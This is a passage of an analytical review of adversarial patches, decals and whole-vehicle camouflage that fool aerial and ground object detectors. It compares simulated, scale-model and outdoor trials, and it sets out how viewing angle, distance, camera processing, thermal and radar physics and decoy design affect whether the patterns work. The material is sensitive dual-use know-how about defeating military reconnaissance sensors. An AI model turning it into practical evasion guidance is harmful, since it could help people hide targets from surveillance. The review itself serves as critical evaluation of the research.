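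Detail too fine for a camera to resolve blends together, because each element of the sensor averages the light that falls on it. Many cameras also have a filter in front of the sensor that blurs the image slightly to prevent false patterns. A fine red and green chequerboard therefore turns a muddy brown. Software that shrinks a digital patch may not imitate this well, and Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real patterns widened with distance. To narrow the gap, they photographed printed images at several distances and fitted a model of air, blur and camera processing to the results.

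Once the team had a more realistic simulation, they found that the broad shapes that worked best at long range were not the ones that worked best close up. At short range, both the fine texture and the broad shapes of a pattern can affect the detector, but at long range only the broad shapes are left. The team therefore fixed the broad shapes mainly for long range and then added fine texture for short range. They were working with pedestrians at up to about 40 metres, beyond which their detectors no longer found people reliably even without an attack. Any pattern meant for use over several kilometres would face the same conflict. A patch that appears at a size its designer did not allow for may fail, as may have happened in RAND's desert trial.

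Small patches viewed through wide-angle lenses start to lose their effect within a few metres. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, and the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres.

### Viewing angle

A flat patch on a roof looks shorter when the camera is not directly overhead. Its apparent length along the line of sight is its true length multiplied by the cosine of the nadir angle, the angle between that line and straight down. The patch appears at 87% of its true length at 30°, half at 60° and about a third at 70°.

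If the drone stays at the same height, the range also grows as the view becomes more oblique. From 40 metres up, the 2-metre decal measures 36 by 36 pixels when the camera is directly overhead. At 60° from vertical, the range doubles to 80 metres, which halves both dimensions, and the slant halves one of them again. That leaves 18 by 9 pixels, an eighth of the original area. In rendered tests, attack success falls with both angle and altitude. The slant has the opposite effect on a pattern on the side of a vehicle, which a camera directly above cannot see.

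Rotating a patch in its own plane can weaken it more than tilting it. Schack and colleagues' patch still worked when tilted by about 40° in either direction, but lost its effect when rotated by more than 20°, even though they had accounted for rotation when computing the pattern. A force that puts patches on vehicles cannot control this rotation, because it cannot choose the direction from which a drone approaches.

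### Camera processing, compression and resizing

Before a camera outputs an image, its image signal processor fills in missing colour values, removes noise, corrects for the colour of the light and adjusts the contrast. Manufacturers do this differently, so a pattern that depends on exact colours can stop working when the camera changes.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. One person carried a patch and another, as a control, did not. A well-known older patch hid its carrier from the detector in 35% of the pictures from a Canon camera, 10% to 20% from four other devices and none from an iPhone. Each figure comes from only 20 pictures, so the smaller differences may be chance. A patch of random noise never hid its carrier on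 any of the six devices.

The team then computed a patch that allowed for camera differences. Their program alternated between improving the patch and adjusting a simulated image processor to weaken the patch. The finished patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on every device. A version computed without the simulated processor still succeeded in 55% to 85%, so much of the improvement over the older patch came from other parts of the method. The older patch is more worrying for testers, because anyone who tried it only with the iPhone would have concluded that it was harmless.

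Compression offered little protection. JPEG, a common format for still images, discards fine detail that people are unlikely to notice. It reduced the success of the full patch only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and it raised the success of two weaker versions from about 70% to about 90%. These were close-range photographs in which the patch covered many pixels. Drone video may be much more heavily compressed, and a roof patch seen from the air covers far fewer pixels, so compression might disrupt it more.

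The last loss of detail happens in software, because detectors usually work on images of a fixed size, such as 640 by 640 pixels for Wei and colleagues and 256 by 256 for Woo and Lee. If software shrinks a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 640, the 36-pixel decal becomes 18 pixels wide and the finest repeat that survives doubles to about 22 centimetres. Some systems cut large frames into tiles instead, which preserves the detail. The band-limit calculation should therefore use the ground sample distance of the image that enters the model, which may be coarser than the camera's.

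### Thermal and radar sensors

An ordinary camera records reflected visible light, while a thermal camera mainly records infrared radiation that objects give off themselves. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and its emissivity, which is how readily the material radiates heat. Two inks that look different to the eye can have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so the printed pattern disappears in a thermal image. It may return faintly in strong sun, when dark areas warm up more than light ones. The TNO overlays had some effect across infrared and visible images, but only because software added them directly to each image.

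An attack on a thermal detector needs a pattern of warm and cool areas. Researchers have made such patterns on people with small light bulbs and with patches of aerogel, a very good insulator. Vehicles are harder, partly because heat spreads through metal and blurs the pattern's edges, and partly because the engine changes the background temperature. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) reports that two earlier infrared attacks on model cars needed a new pattern for each image and worked only from level height and within about 30° of head-on. A drone would rarely stay within that range.

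Radar sends out radio waves, often a few centimetres long, and records the echoes. These depend mainly on an object's shape, material and angle to the radar. A layer of ordinary ink is far thinner than the wavelength and does not conduct electricity, so it hardly changes the echo. Changing the echo requires metal, radar-absorbing material or a different shape.

The same physics determines what a decoy has to reproduce. The right outline, colours and shadow may be enough for a camera. For a thermal sensor, a dummy tank also needs a warm engine area and exhaust, and warm tracks if it is supposed to have been driving. It should heat and cool at roughly the same rate as a real tank, since a thin shell loses heat soon after sunset while tons of steel stay warm. For radar, it needs conducting surfaces and corners in about the right places. Three small metal plates at right angles return a strong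 echo, but a radar that produces detailed images may show them as a single bright point where a tank would give several. If the radar also measures speed, a decoy of a moving vehicle has to move.

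## Tests in rendered scenes and with scale models

Outdoors, light, haze, range and viewing angle all change at the same time. If a team photographs two patches an hour apart, the shadows move in between, and no pilot can fly a drone along exactly the same path twice. If the second patch does better, the team cannot be sure that the patch was the reason. Some researchers therefore test patterns in computer-generated scenes, and others use tabletop scale models.

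### Why researchers simulate

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional model of a scene, including the positions of the sun and the camera. A researcher can change the pattern on a vehicle and keep everything else the same. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *PADetBench* that field tests cannot match this control, and that published comparisons between attacks are often unfair because the shadows and camera angles differ. Field tests are also slow and expensive, and printing and photography introduce losses that nobody can fully control.

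The team built a benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on a video-game engine. For each attack they rendered 7,200 images, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three places. As controls, they rendered the same situations with unaltered objects and with random noise on the objects. They took 23 attacks from earlier papers and ran 48 detectors on the images. Their success rate is the relative fall in recall:

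success rate = 1 − (recall with the attack / recall without it)

ACTIVE, a 2023 pattern that covers the whole car, exceeded 70% against some detectors, while other vehicle patterns never reached 20%. Most vehicle patterns had little effect on newer detectors, including recent versions of YOLO. Attacks that hide people mostly stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that this is because the vehicle patterns were designed for a solid object seen from many sides, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches. They also found that a detector's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would resist an attack.

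Many attacks did worse in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. The benchmark used both newer detectors and a wider range of conditions, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the drop.

Lian and colleagues call these attacks physical, but they printed nothing for the benchmark. They loaded each pattern into the simulator as a surface texture, so its colours reached the virtual car exactly as designed. A renderer can also control only the conditions its programmers have modelled. CARLA can show the same fog to 48 detectors, but that fog only approximates real fog.

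### A roof decal in 2,534 rendered views

Shrestha and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for testing their decals mainly on rendered images. They built their scenes in AirSim, a drone simulator, with a virtual camera much like that of a small commercial drone. The camera viewed each vehicle from eight sides, at heights of about 20 to 60 metres and nadir angles of 0° to 70°, always in clear weather. The software recorded the camera's exact position for every image, whereas a field team could only estimate it. The camera did not move during an exposure, so the images have no motion blur.

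The team computed 2-metre decals from views of seven civilian vehicles and tested them on three others (a box truck and two pickups) in 2,534 views. They ran eleven models on these views: six ordinary segmentation models, four detectors, and CLIPSeg, which marks whatever a user describes in words. The team had used the internals of only two of these models, SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, to compute the decals. The table gives success rates for the decal limited to colours the team's printer could reproduce. The control is an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

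| Model | Type | Decal | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN | Segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt | Segmentation | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 |
| UPerNet-Swin | Segmentation | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Word prompt | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
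| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Word prompt | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

The highest figure, for DeepLabv3, is the least trustworthy because the model located the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 views (27%) even without a decal. CLIPSeg's raw rates are also high, but an ordinary cargo marking made it fail in about a third of the views.

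The decal had little more effect on the detectors than the cargo marking did. When the attack succeeded, it often pushed scores only slightly below the detection threshold. In the RetinaNet examples that Shrestha and colleagues show, vehicle scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, so a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would have kept all the detections.

The decal's measured effect can depend heavily on which control it is compared with, even when both controls are the same size as the decal. A plain grey square defeated SegFormer-B0 in 8.2% of the views, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. The decal's gain on that model is therefore 12.7 points over the cargo marking but only 4.5 points over the grey square.

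A force that puts a pattern on the roof of a plain-roofed truck could even make the truck easier for a model to find. SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of the box truck's featureless body, and a grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of the views. The cargo marking improved it in 98%. The computed decal also improved the outline on average, but by less than the marking.

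For SegFormer-B0, the team also broke down the results by viewing angle, again leaving out views in which the model missed the plain vehicle.

| Nadir angle | Views counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 357 | 28.9% |
| 10° to 20° | 217 | 22.6% |
| 20° to 30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| 30° to 40° | 394 | 7.4% |
| 40° to 50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| 50° to 60° | 228 | 0.9% |
| 60° to 70° | 80 | 0.0% |

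The team computed the decal only from views within 8° of vertical. Some of the decline probably comes from using it outside that range, so 60° can't be assumed to be a safe angle. An attacker who expected oblique cameras would include oblique views in the calculation, and might put the decal on the side of the vehicle instead of the roof.

Height had an even stronger effect. In views from nearly overhead, the success rate was 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% at 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. With this camera, the decal is about 57 pixels wide from 25 metres and 25 pixels wide from 56 metres. It covers the same share of the roof from both heights, so the most likely cause of the decline is loss of detail. Time of day made less difference, with success rates of 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening.

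The detectors showed no such pattern. Their rates stayed between 0% and 11% at every angle. For RetinaNet, the decal succeeded in 3.2% of views at about 15° and the control in 2.6%. At about 65°, the decal succeeded in 5.5% and the control in 5.4%.

These results come from many views of only three vehicles, none of them military. Results differed most between the vehicles at low heights, where the attack was strongest, so a fourth vehicle could easily give a rate far from 69.1%.

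### One decal for every view, or one for each

A printed decal has to work on any vehicle that carries it and from any camera position. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this requirement weakens the attack. They picked 24 views from directly overhead, evenly spaced through the test set, without regard to whether any attack had worked on them. For each view they computed a separate decal to fool SegFormer-B0 in that one image, and compared the results with those of universal decals computed once from 855 training views.

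| Decal | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| Universal, unrestricted | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Fitted to the view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| Fitted to the view, unrestricted | 100% | 47.0% |

The fitted decals worked every time and made the model miss large parts of the vehicle outside the decals, while the universal decals mostly affected the pixels beneath them. The 41.7% is higher than the 28.9% for all near-vertical views, but the 24 views show only the two pickups, not the box truck, for which the decal tended to improve the model's outline.

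Having to work for many views at once weakened the universal decals more than unfamiliar vehicles did. In a separate check, an unrestricted universal decal removed only 3.3% of the vehicle pixels outside its edges in the images used to compute it, and 2.2% in images of new vehicles.

A fitted decal is impractical as an attack because its maker would need to know in advance the exact image the drone would take, including the position of the vehicle and the shadows, and print the decal before the drone arrived. The team present the fitted results as an upper limit. Research papers often illustrate patch attacks with pictures in which a whole vehicle disappears from the model's output. Such a picture is weak evidence that a printed decal would work, unless the same decal also worked on other vehicles and from other positions.

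The same study shows that an attack can fail because its calculation went wrong. The team computed a decal directly against UPerNet-Swin, a transformer, and it succeeded in only 0.5% of views, compared with 0.3% for the control. During the calculation, the quantity that the program was supposed to reduce had instead risen by 8%. After the team changed how the program scored and adjusted the colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The transformer was still harder to fool than a similar convolutional model, where the corrected attack reached 16.2%. A tester who reports that a model resisted an attack should also show that the calculation behind the attack worked.

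### Whole-vehicle camouflage in the CARLA simulator

A camera on any side of a vehicle can see adversarial camouflage, unlike a decal on one panel. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed such a pattern for an Audi electric car in CARLA, using the internals of YOLOv3.

Their method deals with two problems that a flat patch largely avoids. First, a distant car covers few pixels, so each distant view changes only scattered points of the pattern. The program fills the gaps by copying each change to nearby points on the surface. Second, different views can call for opposite changes to the same panel. The program starts with the view in which the attack is doing worst, then removes any part of each later view's changes that repeats or opposes the earlier ones. Adding both steps cut YOLOv3's average precision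 on the camouflaged car from 11.8% to 2.2%.

The table compares the plain and camouflaged cars, again using average precision. Elevation is the camera's angle above the horizontal, so an elevation of 60° is a nadir angle of 30°.

| Condition | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation 0° | 97.6% | 12.5% |
| Elevation 10° | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| Elevation 30° | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Elevation 60° | 45.3% | 0.0% |
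| Distance 5 m | 60.4% | 1.2% |
| Distance 10 m | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| Distance 15 m | 84.3% | 3.9% |
| Noon | 92.3% | 5.3% |
| Sunset | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| Night | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| Fog | 79.0% | 2.4% |
| Rain | 94.0% | 2.6% |

The camouflage was weakest at ground level. Liang and colleagues put this down to the tyres, which are a strong sign of a car and which the camouflage does not cover. The tyres are hidden from above, but the detector is also much worse at finding any car from there. At 60° it scored only 45.3% on the plain car. The team used detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, few of which show cars from overhead. An armed force would train its detector on aerial images, so the 0.0% score on the camouflaged car at that angle may be due more to the choice of detector than to the camouflage.

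The pattern also worked on five detectors that the team had not used to compute it, reducing their average precision from more than 90% to between 6.3% and 28.3%. The study has no random pattern as a control. However, YOLOv3's average precision was still 86.8% when the same car had an older computed pattern called DAS, so repainting a car does not by itself hide it from this detector. The short test distances are a bigger limitation for military use, because few reconnaissance drones fly within 15 metres of a target.

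Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that CARLA's lighting and materials are too simple, which makes such camouflage patterns less effective. They build their virtual car from photographs. Their program represents the car's surface as many small, soft-edged blobs and estimates each blob's colour, roughness and shininess separately from the light falling on it. The program can then render the same car under a different sky. It changes only the surface colour when computing the camouflage.

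The method also tries to avoid patterns that do well on average but fail in particular conditions. The program keeps a score s for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, which is high where the detector still finds the car. It then chooses the next condition to work on with probability:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / sum over all conditions j of exp(s(j)/τ)

The team set τ to 1, so a condition whose score is 2 points higher than another's comes up about 7.4 times as often. Lou and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising a smooth approximation of the worst case instead of the average. The proof assumes that the scores match the attack's current performance, but they are running averages, so the result holds only approximately.

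To compare their pattern with eight earlier ones, the team rendered 4,320 views in CARLA, with six kinds of weather, distances of 5 to 20 metres and elevations from 0° to 90°. The average precision of YOLOv3, the detector the pattern was made for, fell from 52.5% on the plain car to 2.3%. Averaged over six detectors, it fell from 61.3% to 6.8%, or to 12.6% without the relightable surface. The pattern had much less effect on two larger and newer models. DINO, a transformer-based detector, fell from 89.9% to 74.2%, and GLIP, which was trained on both images and text, fell from 93.9% to 67.5%.

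### What a scale model preserves

An object stays the same size in an image if its length and its distance from the camera are divided by the same number. A 1:24 model car half a metre from a camera looks as large as a real car at 12 metres. A decal printed at the same scale covers the same share of the roof, and the same number of pixels, as the full-size decal on the real car. A scale trial is therefore a reasonable test of printed colours and of the detail that survives at a given size in the image, as long as the model carries a real print and a real camera photographs it.

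Tests with scale models understate the effect of haze because the camera is much closer to the target. Suppose that haze halves the contrast of a real vehicle at 2 kilometres. A 1:24 model would look the same size from 83 metres, but haze over that distance would remove only about 3% of the contrast. The glossy paint on a toy also reflects light differently from dusty military paint, and vinyl lies flatter on a small moulded roof than on a large ribbed one. The photographer usually holds the camera still, whereas a drone moves and vibrates. At such close range, a lens may also be unable to keep the whole model in focus. Shrestha and colleagues accept most of these limits for their own trial, and ask readers not to take its result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

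### Model aircraft

Some of the researchers behind the CARLA benchmark had earlier used model aircraft. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) computed patches to hide aircraft from ten detectors. They placed some patches on the aircraft and others on the ground beside it, which would avoid having to touch the aircraft. The digital tests defined average precision without a patch as 100%. A patch on the aircraft cut YOLOv2's score to 6.3%, compared with 94.2% for random noise. A newer transformer-based detector scored 73.6% with the patch on the aircraft and 57.9% with the patch beside it.

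The physical tests were much more limited. In one, the team photographed the patches and pasted the photos onto aircraft in an aerial image, which tests how the camera changes the patches' colours but not the effect of distance or angle. In the other, they photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. They report strong effects on most of the targets and show example pictures, but give no success rate, so readers cannot tell how often the patches failed or compare angles.

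In two papers, the pattern is on the ground around the aircraft. *CBA* (2023) reports that such patterns worked in extensive trials with scale models. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) starts from the observation that background patterns work better when they are larger and closer to the target. An air force could lay and remove panels on the apron more easily than it could repaint an aircraft, though anyone looking at the image would probably notice the panels.

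### Printed camouflage on 1:24 cars

Both recent camouflage teams also printed their patterns and stuck them on 1:24 model cars. Liang and colleagues photographed theirs all the way around the car, from three elevations and three distances. The camouflage was less effective than in the simulator and again did worst from low angles.

Distance had opposite effects in the two tests. In CARLA, the detector's score on the camouflaged car rose slightly from 5 to 15 metres, which means the attack got weaker. With the model car, the score fell as the camera moved away. The team think this is probably because the detector does worse at longer range, and even the uncovered tyres become harder to see. A falling score is therefore evidence of better camouflage only if the detector can still find a plain car at the same distance.

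Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern on their model car, a small Audi Q5. They photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size, and from elevations of 30° and 60°. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision under three levels of light.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
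| DTA (2022) | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |
| Lou and colleagues (2026) | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

The relightable pattern did best under every light, but YOLOv3 still scored 28.4% against it, compared with 2.3% in the simulator. The two figures cover different angles and lighting, so the gap can't be attributed to printing alone. Still, the pattern's near-total success in CARLA did not carry over to the toy car, which the detector otherwise handled well.

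The 2025 pattern is a clearer example of simulated results not carrying over to a scale model. In its makers' simulation, light made little difference, and the detector scored 1.9% at night and 5.3% at noon. On the model car, the pattern worked about as well as ACTIVE in normal light, but in low light the detector recovered to 81.5%. The 2025 pattern had also beaten ACTIVE against the same detector in CARLA, but on the model car ACTIVE was ahead by 23 points on average. Lou and colleagues print two tables of the CARLA results with some of the labels switched, but the 2025 pattern is ahead in both.

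The likely explanation is that the simulator's dim and bright light differed too much from real light. Careless copying is unlikely, since three of the 2025 pattern's developers, including its lead author, also worked on the 2026 study. A buyer who used CARLA to choose the more dangerous of these two patterns for a physical test would have picked the wrong one.

### Printed decals on die-cast vehicles

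Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar check on their roof decal, and theirs is the most carefully reported of the scale trials. They printed the decal in miniature, put it on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of pictures, indoors and on a driveway, all from nearly overhead. Each pair had one picture with the decal and one without, taken seconds apart from the same camera position so that the light and exposure would match.

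The team had planned to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but they assembled the frame incorrectly, so they calculated the distance from each model's known length and its length in pixels. The equivalent heights ranged from 11.6 to 49 metres, and 21 of the 24 pairs fell within the simulation's range.

RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 of those pairs, both with and without the decal. The other three pairs came from the closest camera position. RetinaNet found the plain vehicle in two of them, and in one of the two the decal worked, lowering the score from 0.570 to 0.356. The team left this success out of the result because the camera was below the simulated height range. This was fair, since they excluded all three pairs from that position regardless of outcome, but reporting only "no successes" omits the one sign that the decal may work at close range.

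Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the trial detected no transfer from simulation but was too small to rule out the simulated near-vertical rate, which they give as 12.1%. They do not say which model had that rate. It cannot be RetinaNet, the model in the trial, because the decal's overall rate against RetinaNet was 5.1% and no detector exceeded 11% at any angle. It does not match SegFormer-B0 either, whose near-vertical rate was 28.9%.

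The 5.1% rate is the more suitable comparison, and it makes the trial even less informative. If the decal had fooled RetinaNet as often on the models as in the simulation, 21 independent attempts would still have had about a one-in-three chance of producing no successes. The attempts were not fully independent, since the pictures came from only seven camera poses. The decal also sat on a pickup's cargo bed, although the team had designed it for a roof.

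The team had also hoped to test the segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, where the simulated effect was much larger. It had outlined the plain vehicle well enough in 1,800 of the 2,534 rendered views, but did so in only 5 of the 24 photographs of the undecorated scale models. At the closest position, its outlines had almost no overlap with the vehicle. RetinaNet, however, gave the plain vehicle a score of at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 photographs. The scale models may have filled too much of the frame, or SegFormer-B0, which was trained on rendered vehicles, may have handled their proportions and shiny surfaces poorly. The team discovered the problem only after the session, though a few test photographs of the undecorated scale models would have revealed it beforehand.

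## Outdoor trials with full-size targets

Two teams have put printed patches on or near full-size vehicles and filmed them from above. Du and colleagues, from two universities in Adelaide, call physical attacks on aerial detectors a realistic threat. But Hartnett and colleagues, from RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, conclude that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. Both teams used detectors that are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated either trial with a newer one.

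### Three cars, a street and a car park

The Adelaide team computed separate patches for a side street below a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and for a car park with about 400 spaces, which they filmed from a drone at 60 metres. Before printing anything, they collected 780 training pictures of the street and 500 of the car park. They computed the patches from these pictures and the internals of the detector, a YOLOv3 model trained on public overhead images of cars, with random changes in patch size, brightness and contrast, and rotations of up to 20 degrees. An attacker in this position knows which detector the enemy has, where the vehicle will be and roughly what the enemy's camera will show.

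The roof patch was one square metre of coated paper. The three strips, each 20 centimetres wide, lay on the ground around three sides of the car, so a driver could park inside them without attaching anything to the car.

For the digital tests, Du and colleagues defined an average objectness reduction rate:

average objectness reduction = average over all cars of (s − s′) / s

Here s is a car's objectness score in the original image, and s′ is its score in the same image with the patch pasted in. Outdoors there is no such pair of images, because a car either has a sheet on its roof or does not. The team therefore compared averages from separate pieces of video:

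objectness score ratio = mean score with the patch / mean score without it

A ratio of 0.25 means that the car's score fell by 75%. Subtracting the ratio from 1 puts the outdoor results on nearly the same scale as the digital ones. Suppose a car scores 0.9 and 0.6 in two views without a patch, and 0.3 and 0.5 with one. The digital measure is the average of the two reductions, 67% and 17%, which is 42%. The outdoor measure is the total score with the patch divided by the total without it, or 0.8 divided by 1.5. That gives a ratio of 0.53, or a reduction of 47%.

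The team ran the digital tests on ordinary images, then again after software had added snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or a change in brightness. As a control, they pasted in random patterns of the same size. The table gives the average reduction in objectness.

| Place and pattern | Computed | Random | Computed, with weather | Random, with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | 71.2% | 29.0% | 61.5% | 30.3% |
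| Side street, strips | 81.4% | 22.0% | 70.6% | 29.1% |
| Car park, roof patch | 87.8% | 51.3% | 76.8% | 29.4% |

Simulated weather reduced the effectiveness of each computed pattern by about 10 percentage points. The patterns still did much better than random ones, so bad weather weakens the attack but doesn't stop it, at least in simulation.

The outdoor trial used a grey, a white and a blue car. The team could not lay strips in the car park because the cars stood too close together. Civil aviation approval and staff were also hard to arrange, so the results are missing many combinations. The table lists the reduction in objectness.

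| Place and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey | 74.9% | 74.5% | 65.7% | 57.1% |
| Side street, white | 71.5% | 80.3% | 71.4% | 25.2% |
| Car park, grey | 49.1% | not tested | not tested | not possible |
| Car park, white | 25.4% | not tested | not tested | not possible |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 79.2% | not tested | not possible |

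On the side street, the printed roof patch worked about as well as it had in the digital test, which predicted a reduction of 71%. The six outdoor results were between 66% and 80%. This is the best evidence so far that a printed pattern can keep its effect on a full-size vehicle seen from above.

The car park results are much worse for the attacker. The digital test predicted that the patch would lower the score by 88%, but it lowered the grey car's score by only 49% and the white car's by 25%. The digital test also predicted a stronger attack in the car park than on the street, but the two cars that the team tested in both places lost far more of their score on the street. The extra 20 metres of height may be part of the reason, but the camera and the patch design also differed, so the trial cannot separate the causes. The blue car's score fell by 79%, but that car stood in the shade and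 had a visibly lower score than the others before the team put a patch on it.

### What the Adelaide trial leaves open

Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but printed only computed patches, so nobody knows how much of the outdoor effect came from covering the roof with paper. This matters a great deal in the car park, where a random pattern lowered scores by 51% in the digital tests, more than the computed patch did outdoors on the grey or the white car. The strips around the white car lowered its score by 25% outdoors, against 22% for random strips in the digital tests. The evidence for the roof patch on the side street is stronger, because its weakest outdoor result is more than twice the digital figure for a random pattern.

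A detector can also still find a car after a large fall in the score. If the white car in the car park scored about 0.9 without a patch, a reduction of 25% would leave it at about 0.67, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. The grey car would score about 0.46, just below the threshold on average and presumably above it in many frames. The team defined the normalised detection rate to measure this effect. It is the share of frames with a detection when the patch is present, divided by the share without it. They plot this rate for the roof patches over the whole range of thresholds, but not for the strips.

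There is little video. At 25 frames per second, the 4,699 side-street frames with patterns last just over three minutes, and the 526 frames without them last 21 seconds. The car park footage has about 43 seconds with patches and 42 without. Successive frames of the same parked car are nearly identical, so the useful sample is only a handful of cars and conditions. The paper summarises the outdoor reductions as 25% to 85%, but the largest reduction in its results is 80%.

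The car's motion seems to have weakened the attack slightly. The grey car's score fell by about 75% when parked and 66% when moving. The balcony viewpoint was fixed, whereas a reconnaissance drone usually moves. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025), led by researchers at China's Air Force Engineering University, argues that work on attacking drones' detectors has largely neglected motion blur and printing. Its method simulates blur when calculating the patch, and it reports that this raised the success rate under blur by 19.2%.

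The trial by Du and colleagues supports a claim about cameras at 40 to 60 metres. They also present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, which goes well beyond what they tested. In the satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used, which have a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof patch would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, and the strips would be less than one pixel wide.

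### Strips that worked better on screen

The strips beat the roof patch in the digital tests, but outdoors the roof patch did better on both cars, even though the strips use almost twice as much paper. A force that chose a design from the digital results would have picked the one that performed worse outdoors.

Woo and Lee offer an explanation. A roof patch is fixed to the car, so it stays in the same place relative to it from frame to frame. The strips work through the car's surroundings, such as the texture of the road and the contrast at the car's edges. Software can place them perfectly, which people laying paper on tarmac cannot do, and a slightly different viewpoint or a shadow changes how the strips line up with the car. The calculation supports this explanation, because the program varied the strips' size and angle but its list of random changes has no sideways shift, so it never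 included a strip that was a hand's width too far from the door. The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require moving the strips by known amounts and filming the result.

The reversal also depends on which digital measure is used. In 2026, Woo and Lee recomputed the patches, added a version with strips on only two sides of the car, and measured mAP as well as objectness. The table gives their results on ordinary images for patterns computed without simulated weather. With no pattern, the detector's mAP was 56.2%.

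| Pattern | Objectness reduction, computed | Objectness reduction, random | mAP, computed | mAP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

In the digital tests, the three strips clearly outperform the roof patch on objectness. The roof patch does slightly better on mAP, where a lower score means a stronger attack, and it stays ahead when the team adds weather to the calculation, the test images or both. Outdoors, the roof patch has a large lead, which reverses the digital ranking by objectness but matches the ranking by mAP.

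In this table, a random roof patch alone cut mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed patch. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns, rather than mere covering, caused most of the drop in performance. This is true for objectness, but for mAP it is true only of the strips on two sides. Because random noise on the roof greatly reduces this detector's performance on screen, the lack of a printed control in the Adelaide trial is a more serious problem.

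### One trial, cited as two

The digital tests by Woo and Lee are new and agree closely with the earlier ones, but the outdoor results are those of Du and colleagues. A reader could easily take them for a second trial, because the paper describes printing the patches, placing them on grey, white and blue cars and recording video at 25 frames per second. The caption of its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven score ratios are the same as theirs. The frame counts also match, since the 2026 paper's 5,225 frames for the side street and 2,126 for the car park are the sums of the Adelaide team's frames with and without patterns (4,699 + 526 and 1,084 + 1,042).

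There is therefore no independent replication of the Adelaide trial, and the duplicate has already caused confusion. Shrestha and colleagues, whose own decals failed on die-cast vehicles, cite two papers based on the same video as evidence both that printed patches work and that they mostly do not. In the same section, they cite Du and colleagues as reporting that the attack carries over to the physical world, and Woo and Lee as reporting a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness. They say that their own failure is consistent with Woo and Lee's paper and the desert trial.

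Both descriptions fit part of the data, since the roof patch still worked on the street and the strips did not. But anyone counting papers for and against would count this trial once on each side.

### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, a garage, loose rubble and scattered Joshua trees. The photographer recorded 22 video sequences. Most of the footage is from 400 feet (about 120 metres), though the drone sometimes climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. Sun glare off metal and glass, dust from the wheels, and trees that sometimes hid part of the Jeep made conditions difficult for both the detector and the patches.

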